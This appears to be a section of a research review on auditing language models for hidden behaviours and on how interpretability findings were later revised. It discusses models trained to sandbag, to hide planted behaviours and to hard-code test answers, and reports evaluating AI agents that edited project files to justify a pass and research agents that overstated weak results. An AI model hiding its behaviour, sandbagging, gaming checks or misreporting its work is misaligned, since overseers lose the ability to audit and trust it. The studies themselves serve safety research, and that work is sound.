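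Each person can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later studies therefore used AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that one of its agents found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

"AuditBench" allows a larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained the models, either mildly or strongly, not to admit to the behaviour, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, which could chat with the target and, in most configurations, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about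 the behaviour, and another model judged whether any were right. The team ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Uses activations? | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Many raw texts for the target to continue, written by a helper model | No | 58.0 |
| Many prompts that make the target write the user's messages, with the same helper | No | 53.2 |
| Many prompts with the target's first words already filled in, with the same helper | No | 51.6 |
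| Nothing | No | 35.5 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9 |
| Steering the target towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

Without the helper model, the three best techniques did no better than chat alone (34.5% to 35.0%), mostly because the auditor used them rarely or badly.

The study also included five tools that read or change activations. Their benefit depended on how the team had trained the target. After the milder training against admission, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models, but the rate stayed at about 34% on conversation-trained ones. After the stronger training, the auditor did worse with the tools than without them, by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

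A tool can help and still not be worth using when others help more. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. In one such model, the auditor found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. Activation oracles led it to the answer in 14 runs, and two of the helper-written prompting tools did so in 15.

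Tools sometimes found the right evidence, but the auditor failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger auditor might do better, so these results depend on both the tools and the auditor.

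The absolute success rates are hard to interpret because a run counts as a success if any of ten guesses is right, and every model has something to find. An auditor that listed ten common worries without talking to the model would presumably be right sometimes, and its score would be a useful baseline. The comparison between tools is more reliable because every configuration allowed the same number of guesses.

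### An audit that included innocent models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured false alarms as well as misses. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A red team of three or four people prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not, and some of those three had odd but harmless habits. A blue team of similar size had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each of the others.

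| Model | What it really did | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training access (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25 | 96 |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93 | 49 |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Innocent | 91 | 49 |
| Yew | Innocent | 95 | 95 |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew, in effect a copy of the trusted model the team used for comparison, got the highest score.

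In the first phase, the team flagged one of the two sandbagging models and all three of the others. At those rates, a flag would halve the odds that a model was sandbagging (a hit rate of 0.5 divided by a false-positive rate of 1). Five models are too few for a reliable rate, and the rules encouraged the team to give extreme probabilities. But the result shows that an audit can go badly wrong when harmless oddities look like evidence.

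Access to activations would have helped with Cedar. Reading its transcripts revealed nothing suspicious, and prompting raised its scores less than it raised those of some benign models. Probes trained to separate honest from dishonest statements gave Cedar clearly higher scores than the trusted model on many tests. The team didn't rely on the probes, partly because harmless behaviors in Baobab also triggered them. Maple's probe scores also looked suspicious when the team compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when it used a larger and more varied set.

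A positive control prevented one mistake. The team told each model to underperform and checked whether its probe scores rose. Oak's scores didn't rise, so the team ignored the probes for Oak. Later analysis confirmed that those probes could not detect Oak's sandbagging.

The most effective method was to train models on a single correct answer to a test and measure how much their scores improved, without interpreting anything. Cedar improved strongly, which exposed its sandbagging. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew, or train Oak on the one test where it sandbagged. Later analysis found that Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points on that test. The method also raised a false alarm when a model that wasn't sandbagging gained 10 points on a science test.

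After the game, Taylor and colleagues also examined autoencoder features. Features about errors, hedging and refusals were among the most active in the sandbagging models. But in the original Llama model, which was not sandbagging, the most active feature on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though it had not refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for evidence of sandbagging.

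Auditors do better against easier targets. In a trial game with simpler models, the same blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, was moderately suspicious of the other, and flagged no innocent models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Two harmless models give little evidence about false alarms, because a method that flagged half of all harmless models would clear both a quarter of the time.

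### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

The main objection to these tests is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a large amount of data about a single topic, which can leave traces throughout its activations. In "AuditBench", having the model continue raw text succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against admitting it. Because these models learned the behaviour from raw text, the tool's success may come partly from how the team planted it.

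Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested the objection directly. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military, in two small open models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the behaviour appeared about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model only because it showed the behaviour more often.

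The most realistic method altered part of the data from one stage of the model's original training, so the model learned the planted behaviour along with everything else. Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average across all the directly trained models, but only 10.8% of the time in models made this way. Another 96 models learned from the outputs of models that already had a behaviour. When those teacher models had acquired the behaviour through training, the oracles' accuracy was 16.3%.

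Beyond that, the ranking of training methods changed with the tool, the behaviour and the underlying model. Diluting the training data with unrelated text, which an earlier study had found to make behaviours harder to detect, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The variation doesn't seem to be noise, because shuffling the order of the training data changed the scores very little, although the team checked this for only one behaviour.

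These results are good evidence that a tool's score on one set of planted models can't be taken as its general accuracy, but they don't show which planted models most resemble natural ones. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the behaviours were trivial. The oracles also read activations from prompts unrelated to the behaviour. If a model's activations contain no trace of its submarine behaviour while it discusses gardening, an oracle is right to find nothing there. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect fewer traces of the behaviour rather than the tool's failure to read them.

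Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that models a red team trains directly to sandbag may be harder to catch than models that pick it up by accident. If a model has to work out when to underperform, its plan might show up in its written reasoning. But they think real sandbaggers might resist retraining better than theirs did. Casper and colleagues similarly thought image triggers might be much easier to find than real bugs, and recommended their benchmark only as one source of evidence.

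Researchers have mostly responded by varying and checking the planted models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models built in many ways, matching how often the behaviour appears, and including models trained on another model's outputs. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that a planted model shows the behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has natural-looking outputs and activations. When they planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning, training on pairs of better and worse answers changed the model less than training on example answers did. A planted model that passes these checks is more like the model it came from, but a natural behaviour might still be stored differently.

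The most direct test of the objection is to try the same tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues did so, and none of their three tools helped. But their predictors already knew the behaviour, whereas an auditor has to discover it. The difference in results could therefore come from the difference in task as well as from the planting.

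## Which well-known findings were revised after checks?

Nobody has a set of correct answers to check published findings about ordinary networks against, so the best substitute is to see what changed when researchers re-examined well-known findings. This report has already covered three such cases: the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning depended on the text collection, the two accounts of how a network combines permutations, and the autoencoder scores that random networks could match. The six cases in this section cover other methods. All six findings changed, so they don't indicate how many findings hold up.

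### Where a model stores a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. In their method, causal tracing, they first run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then add random noise to the word vectors of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model answer incorrectly. They repeat the noisy run but restore one internal activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes much more probable, that activation carries information the model uses to recall the fact.

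The noise lowered the probability of the model's answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the perceptrons' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention heads' contributions recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that perceptrons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name. To test this, they built ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one such perceptron. ROME succeeded 99.8% of the time on a standard test, but plain fine-tuning of a single layer succeeded 99.6% of the time, so success on this test was weak evidence about where facts are stored.

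*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results barely predicted how well edits worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best where the tracing signal is strongest. The paper tested this for each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, where ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

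Those percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variance for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

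The average pattern has held up. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same site in four newer models, two of which fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In those two, the best layers for editing overlapped with the site but did not match it exactly, so they chose which layers to edit by trying them. Tracing looks less dependable for single facts. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording, though this is only one fact.

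Conversely, a successful edit is weak evidence of where something is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case where the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model.

Causal tracing therefore gave a roughly correct picture of where facts pass through the model on average, but it was wrong to use that picture to guide editing. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers would work, and they had compared editing success across layers, but only averaged over facts. The fact-by-fact check took 652 small edits at each of nine layers, about 5,900 in total. Meng and colleagues already had the tool for this, so they could have run the check first.

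### A probe that needs no labels

Training a probe to detect whether a model "knows" something normally requires labels, and people may not have the right ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses none. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes

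$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. For one model, this lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. These results looked like good evidence that CCS had found what the model knows, as distinct from what it writes.

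In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the objective can't single out knowledge. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", by outputting $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is the best possible score. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

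"Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model knows without labeled data, by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. On Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in the probe's starting values, instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review in the prompt, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

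No real dataset ends its questions with "Banana", and Alice's stated opinion is also an obvious cue. In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers on texts about companies and mostly correct answers on other topics. Two simpler methods that also use no labels mostly gave the right answer, although Alice's opinion was visible in the activations.

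Burns and colleagues' own check with misleading prompts could not have exposed this problem. Judging by their description, the misleading questions were the same for every example, so unlike "Banana" and "Shed", they gave the probe no competing property that varied from one question to the next.

CCS still works on some datasets. Schouten and Bloem ran it with 30 seeds on Llama-2-7B in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025). Its average accuracy was 99% for statements about cities and 54% for a test of whether one text implies another, and on several datasets accuracy varied a lot between seeds. They also found that the second term of the objective pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary most, which fits the Banana result. Their replacement method has an exact solution, so it does not depend on the seed.

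The accuracy figures that Burns and colleagues reported were sound, but their explanation of the figures was false. They could easily have checked it before publishing by adding a word to the prompts and refitting a small probe. Farquhar and colleagues cite a critique by Huben, from the same month as the original paper, which suggested that a model might contain many truth-like features.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

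In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

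Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the model's activations. Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, slightly better than the roughly 27% on a random network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on a random network. When Li and colleagues edited the activations so that the probe read a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

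In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether an Othello disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white. The probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for black and white.

A disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$, where $m$ is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent, and $t$ is 1 if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. A linear probe can compute weighted sums of $m$ and $t$ but not their product, so it can't read off the colour even if the model stores both values as directions. A probe with a hidden layer can, which explains the gap between the two kinds of probe.

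Nanda and colleagues also confirmed that the model uses these directions. After they added one of them to the activations to flip a disc, the model's predictions averaged 0.10 errors for the new board, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method and 2.72 with no edit. However, the board doesn't fully explain the model's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, perhaps because the task is simpler with fewer empty squares.

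Li and colleagues correctly found that the model tracks the board, but wrongly concluded that its representation was nonlinear. They had run a random-network control and an intervention, but neither tests whether a different choice of labels would make the representation linear. Checking this would have taken little computation, since it only required relabelling the same data and refitting the same linear probe, but somebody had to think of the new labels. By the time *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) appeared, researchers treated the linear board representation as established.

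Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gives another reason to distrust the original linear probes. Garg measured a floor, the accuracy a classifier gets from simple facts about the input without using the model. A classifier given only who placed each disc, ignoring every flip, gets 80% of squares right. The linear black-and-white probe got 74%, so its score was no evidence that the model had worked out any flips. For the new labels, the floor was 81% and the probe reached 99%.

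Garg computed similar floors for three other well-known probing results, using only the inputs and their labels:

| Claim | Floor from the text alone | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 of the variance | 0.22 and 0.36 for two model sizes |
| Llama-2-Chat represents the user's age, gender, education and status | 92% to 98% accuracy | 94% to 98% |
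| Models represent whether a statement is true (trained on number comparisons, tested on translations) | 49% accuracy | 97% |

The text alone could account for the first two results. The probes for truth still do clearly better than the text alone, as do those for the coordinates of places across the world. Letter sequences in the place names explain 61% of the variance in the coordinates, and the probes explain much of the rest. A small margin over the text-only score doesn't refute a claim. In the test of user attributes, for example, the conversations were written to reveal those attributes, so a probe had almost no room to do better than the text.

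### Induction heads and learning from examples

Researchers first worked out how induction heads complete a repeated sequence by studying two-layer models without perceptrons. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) made the more ambitious claim that these heads also play a major role in in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt, such as giving each country's capital after seeing a few examples.

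Large models are much harder to analyse through their weights, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined induction heads in those models by how the heads behave on repeated sequences. Part of its evidence that these heads contribute to in-context learning was that they formed during training as in-context learning increased. But the two could also appear together because both depend on something else.

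*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gave an early reason for doubt. The researchers ranked GPT-J's attention heads by their causal effect on tasks such as naming capitals. The top heads attended to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. But on random repeated tokens, several of these heads did not show the induction pattern. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function vector heads with induction heads in GPT-2 and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that the two are distinct but correlated mechanisms.

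Because induction strength and function vector strength are correlated across heads, an ablation is easy to misread. Suppose a researcher ablates the ten strongest induction heads and accuracy on new tasks drops from 80% to 50%. If three of the ten are also strong function vector heads, those three might account for the whole drop. To find out, she would have to ablate only the other seven.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (mentioned earlier as *Position*), describe the link between induction heads and in-context learning as deeper and more complicated than it first seemed. In-context learning can be limited to an early stage of training. They also cite Yin and Steinhardt's finding that models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorize it in their weights.

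This evidence is compatible with induction heads playing a major role in in-context learning, but the stronger claim that they are its main source in large models looks too broad. Ablating groups of heads already took little compute in 2022. It was harder to know which other heads to compare them with, although researchers could have found those by measuring every head's effect on each task instead of searching for a known attention pattern.

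### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in image classifiers are active mainly for pictures of one class, such as one breed of dog. Zhou and colleagues described such neurons in 2015. The neurons seemed promising for understanding a network because each had a single clear meaning, and it was natural to assume that a good classifier relies on them.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective neurons, which respond mostly to one class of input, by training networks without them. According to Biderman and colleagues, the results showed that these neurons harm performance. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues proposed that the neurons are left over from an early stage of training.

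Retraining tests whether networks need such neurons. Ablating them in a trained network tests only whether that network uses them, because later layers adapt during training to what earlier layers provide. Removing a neuron afterward can therefore do harm even if the network would have performed better had it been trained without that neuron. Someone auditing a single deployed classifier would still need the ablation.

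The neurons do respond to single classes, so the original description was correct, but it was a mistake to infer their importance from how easy they were to interpret. The check required new training runs, which took more compute than fitting another probe, but retraining small image classifiers was practical well before 2021.

### Features for reasoning

In 2025, several groups reported sparse autoencoder features that represent reasoning. Most found them by comparing reasoning with ordinary text, but Galichin and colleagues looked for features that respond to a list of words associated with reasoning. Some groups also amplified their features and found that the model reasoned for longer or became more confident.

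In the check by Ma, Liang and colleagues described earlier, none of the 248 features that had resisted simple word insertions passed a search for counterexamples. The study, which also appeared as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), gives a reason to expect such failures even from a perfect dictionary. In the simplest case, where the dictionary's directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$ from the size of each coefficient and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero.

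Suppose a reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", with a coefficient of 1. The reasoning itself also has length 1, but it takes many forms and is spread over 100 directions with coefficients of 0.1 each. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the autoencoder shrinks the cue's coefficient to 0.8 and sets the 100 reasoning coefficients to zero. The cue alone still separates reasoning texts from ordinary ones very well.

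Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three candidate reasoning features in Gemma-3-12B. On a mathematics competition, two of the features lowered the model's score from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0%, and the third left it unchanged. On a set of difficult science questions, the three features lowered the score from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. This is weak evidence, because strong steering can damage a model whatever the feature represents, but it does count against the idea that amplifying these features improves reasoning. The longer answers in the earlier studies could also come from features for particular words, since amplifying a feature for "wait" would make the model write "wait" more often.

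Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder but selected features by their own method, so they did not directly test the features Galichin's group had reported. Even so, the label "reasoning feature" was broader than the 2025 comparisons justified. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, selecting the features and inserting words took about an hour on one GPU, and searching for counterexamples took about two more hours. Any of the 2025 groups could have run at least the word insertions before publishing.

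### How long the revisions took

The times below run from the preprint of each claim to the preprint of its main check, although some results appeared online before their preprints. The time for class-selective neurons is based only on the years.

| Claim | Check | Result | Time to revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing finds the layers where a model stores facts, which makes them the place to edit | Compare tracing and editing fact by fact | Tracing raised explained variance from 94.7% to 94.8%; the average pattern stands, the guide to editing does not | 11 months |
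| CCS finds what a model knows | Add an irrelevant word or opinion to the prompts | Probes often learned the addition instead; the accuracy was real, the explanation false | 12 months |
| Othello-GPT represents the board non-linearly | Relabel discs by whose turn it is | Linear accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%; right in substance, wrong description | 11 months |
| Induction heads are the main source of in-context learning | Compare them with function vector heads | Two distinct, correlated mechanisms; too broad for large models | About 2.5 years |
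| Class-selective neurons matter to image classifiers | Train networks without them | The neurons damaged performance; right description, wrong inference | About 6 years |
| Some autoencoder features stand for reasoning | Insert words, then search for counterexamples | 45% to 90% responded to inserted words, and none of 248 others passed; too broad | 10 months |

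## How often are the checks done, and who does them?

Most of these revisions took about a year or longer, although some of the checks behind them needed only a few hours of computing. Bennett and colleagues measured how often brain imaging researchers ran such a check by counting the published studies that corrected for multiple tests. The audits of interpretability papers have instead counted how many papers state what their causal claims depend on.

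### What the audits found

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers, including "Interpretability in the Wild" and "Towards Monosemanticity". An identification assumption is a condition that has to hold before an experiment supports a causal claim. Suppose a researcher zeroes neuron N and the model makes more tense errors. To conclude that the model uses N for tense, she has to assume that zeroing N does no general damage and doesn't activate a normally idle pathway.

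None of the ten papers had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some of them in passing and four did not state any. Five papers presented a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else must be true for the claim to hold, and three more did so in part. The two exceptions were Makelov and colleagues' paper and another whose main purpose was to criticize a method.

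Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them, so the counts can't be read as rates for the field. Some of the coding also looks harsh. They record no attempt at falsification in "Interpretability in the Wild", and they name the circuit's completeness as an assumption the paper should have tested. But Wang and colleagues searched for evidence that their circuit was incomplete, and they reported the large gaps they found. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26.

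In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Neither found a section on assumptions, but an abstract would rarely reveal one. They judged that papers used a validation score in place of a statement of assumptions in 19 cases if every disagreement was settled in the paper's favour, and in 26 if every disagreement was settled against it. The 19 included all six papers on sparse autoencoders, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think the published work on patching illusions has made researchers in that area more careful.

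The coders often disagreed. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. Cohen's kappa rescales such figures so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.57 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.26$$

Kappa was 0.43 for the judgement about validation scores. The direction of the result is believable and agrees with Joshi and colleagues' pilot study of how papers word their claims. Neither study shows how many of the claims are false or how many papers ran a control such as a random network.

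### Re-running studies with AI agents

A reviewer who reads only the paper can't tell whether the code does what the paper describes. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that read a project's report, inspect its code and data, and rerun its experiments. The agent that reruns the experiments doesn't see the report, so it can't copy the expected numbers. Other agents check whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the finding extends to another model or new data.

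The team tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them produced by AI research agents and 10 by people. Three of the researchers assessed the same projects with the same checklists, one person per project. Together, people and agents reported 138 problems:

| Who reported the problem | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 67 | 49% |
| Only the AI agents | 51 | 37% |
| Only the people | 20 | 14% |

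Agents and people agreed on more than 80% of judgements in each area. When the agents could read the code but not run it, or saw only the report, agreement fell to about 45%. People took 2.2 hours per project on average, while the agents usually finished in under half an hour, or about an hour for projects written by people.

Some of the 51 extra problems may be false alarms. The agents ran three times, and a project failed a check if it failed in any run. If a single run wrongly failed a sound project 5% of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so 14% of the time. Some disagreements were also about what a check meant, such as whether repeating a block of code counts as redundancy. But the human experts rated the agents' assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

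An AI research agent assigned to replicate the IOI circuit reported strong support for the hypothesis, but its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong one. In another project, removing the proposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing a random one. Bai and colleagues suspect that research agents sometimes repeat published conclusions they have memorized. These cases are therefore poor evidence about human researchers, whose projects failed in other ways. One repository lacked the code for two kinds of experiment described in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

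The evaluating agents need checking too. In early runs, they sometimes violated their instructions by editing a project's files to justify a pass, so the team had to restrict their access. People also caught errors the agents missed, such as a score presented as an average over several tasks when it came from only one.

*Mechanist* (2026) describes a related test in which three AI systems each tried to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, and three human experts and two AI models scored the 48 attempts. The scores measure the systems' performance, so when an attempt fails, someone still has to work out whether the paper or the system was at fault.

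### Thresholds stated in advance

Rerunning the code won't help if the researchers chose their standard of success after seeing the results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a two-layer, 104,448-parameter transformer that tracks three types of bracket. His explanation was a simplified copy of the trained network, with a role assigned to each part. He tested it on that network and on four others trained from different seeds, which he first aligned with the original as well as he could.

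| What the test compares | Threshold | Original network | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.00019 |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

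The original network missed the threshold on the first test by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported a near miss instead of loosening the threshold. He calls its passes on the other three tests trivial. The second test compares the network's weights with a copy of themselves. In the last two, the predicted effect of a component equals the measured effect by mathematical identity, apart from small numerical errors.

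McCann had originally planned to predict effects with attribution patching instead, but the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five seeds. The network had been failing the test, and the replacement method made failure impossible. McCann acknowledges this. He also reports that he changed the training penalty, because the planned one would have put the first threshold out of reach, and that he used 10 million test samples instead of 100 million. Stating the thresholds in advance made these changes visible but did not prevent them.

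Three of the four other seeds passed the test on predictions, but all four failed every other test. The last two tests count as one here, because McCann measured the same quantity for both. These failures led him to the paper's main finding, that networks trained from different seeds store similar information in rotated coordinates. A sparse autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess would, but after a single rotation of those activations, it did almost as well as on the network it was trained on.

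A few other studies have committed themselves in advance. The plan for *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) listed every prediction before the relevant data existed. The paper marks each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and reports that two of the seven results that would count as refutations occurred. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), the result was the opposite of the prediction. For *Explanation Multiplicity*, the researchers wrote two abstracts before their main experiment, one for each possible outcome.

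Registering a plan takes some writing but no extra computing, and researchers give up the freedom to redefine success later. For the past-tense neuron, the plan could be one sentence: ablating N must lower tense accuracy by at least 10 points more than ablating any of 100 random neurons does.

### Disclosure, public review and replication teams

Lin and Liu want conferences to add a disclosure rule to their submission checklists. An abstract would state whether the paper makes a causal claim and what kind of experiment supports it. The main text would list the assumptions and explain how the conclusions change if they fail. Researchers would have to test each core assumption, show how sensitive the result is to it, or say what evidence would count against it. For the IOI circuit, one assumption would be that patching doesn't activate parallel routes.

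The rule is easy to follow because researchers can write a statement instead of running a test, but this also means they could satisfy it with standard phrases. Lin and Liu recognize this risk and ask reviewers to watch for it. Critics could at least use a list of assumptions to decide what to challenge.

Lan and colleagues propose that review continue after publication. Researchers could post replications, negative results and objections on a shared platform at any time. Today these are scattered across forum comments, chat servers and private messages. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence. Software would also record which claims depend on which others, and warn readers when a claim they follow loses its support.

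The checks mainly require reviewers' time. Lan and colleagues point out that checking other people's work brings little prestige or career benefit, and they hope public portfolios of reviews would change that. The platform had no users when they wrote. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

Paid replication teams could do this work. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most important AI safety papers for about $200,000 a year. zroe1 also described one well-received paper as mostly false but did not name it, so readers can't check that judgement.

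*Principles for Meta Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out a plan for such a team, which would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description and then look for anything odd. Computing alone could cost thousands of dollars per paper. If the team and the original researchers still disagreed after discussion, the team would publish the researchers' reply with its own report. The plan's author expects most replications to find that everything works, with two very minor issues at most. He or she also thinks that influential papers are rarely plain wrong, and that their claims are more often true in some sense but incomplete.

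Most of the cases in the previous section fit that description. Repeating Burns and colleagues' experiments would have reproduced their accuracy figures, and only the test with the added "Banana" showed that the explanation was wrong. A replication team would therefore catch such errors only if it also ran new tests.

### Paying or inviting critics

Another safeguard is open critique, in which someone pays or invites researchers to try to break a claim. In reply to zroe1's post, one reader offered $500 for a replication attempt, half for trying in good faith and half if a third party agreed that the result did not replicate. For 10 to 25 hours of work, the full $500 is $20 to $50 an hour before computing costs, and the rate is half that if the result replicates. The second half also rewards finding fault. According to the plan for a replication team, people with a mandate to find bad papers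 will judge papers to be bad whether or not they are. Paying the same amount for either verdict would remove that incentive.

Open critique of this kind is rare. According to the same plan, nobody had yet tried to systematically review and verify empirical AI safety papers. Some competitions ask people to find planted triggers or behaviours, but the organizers already know the answers, so these competitions don't test published claims.

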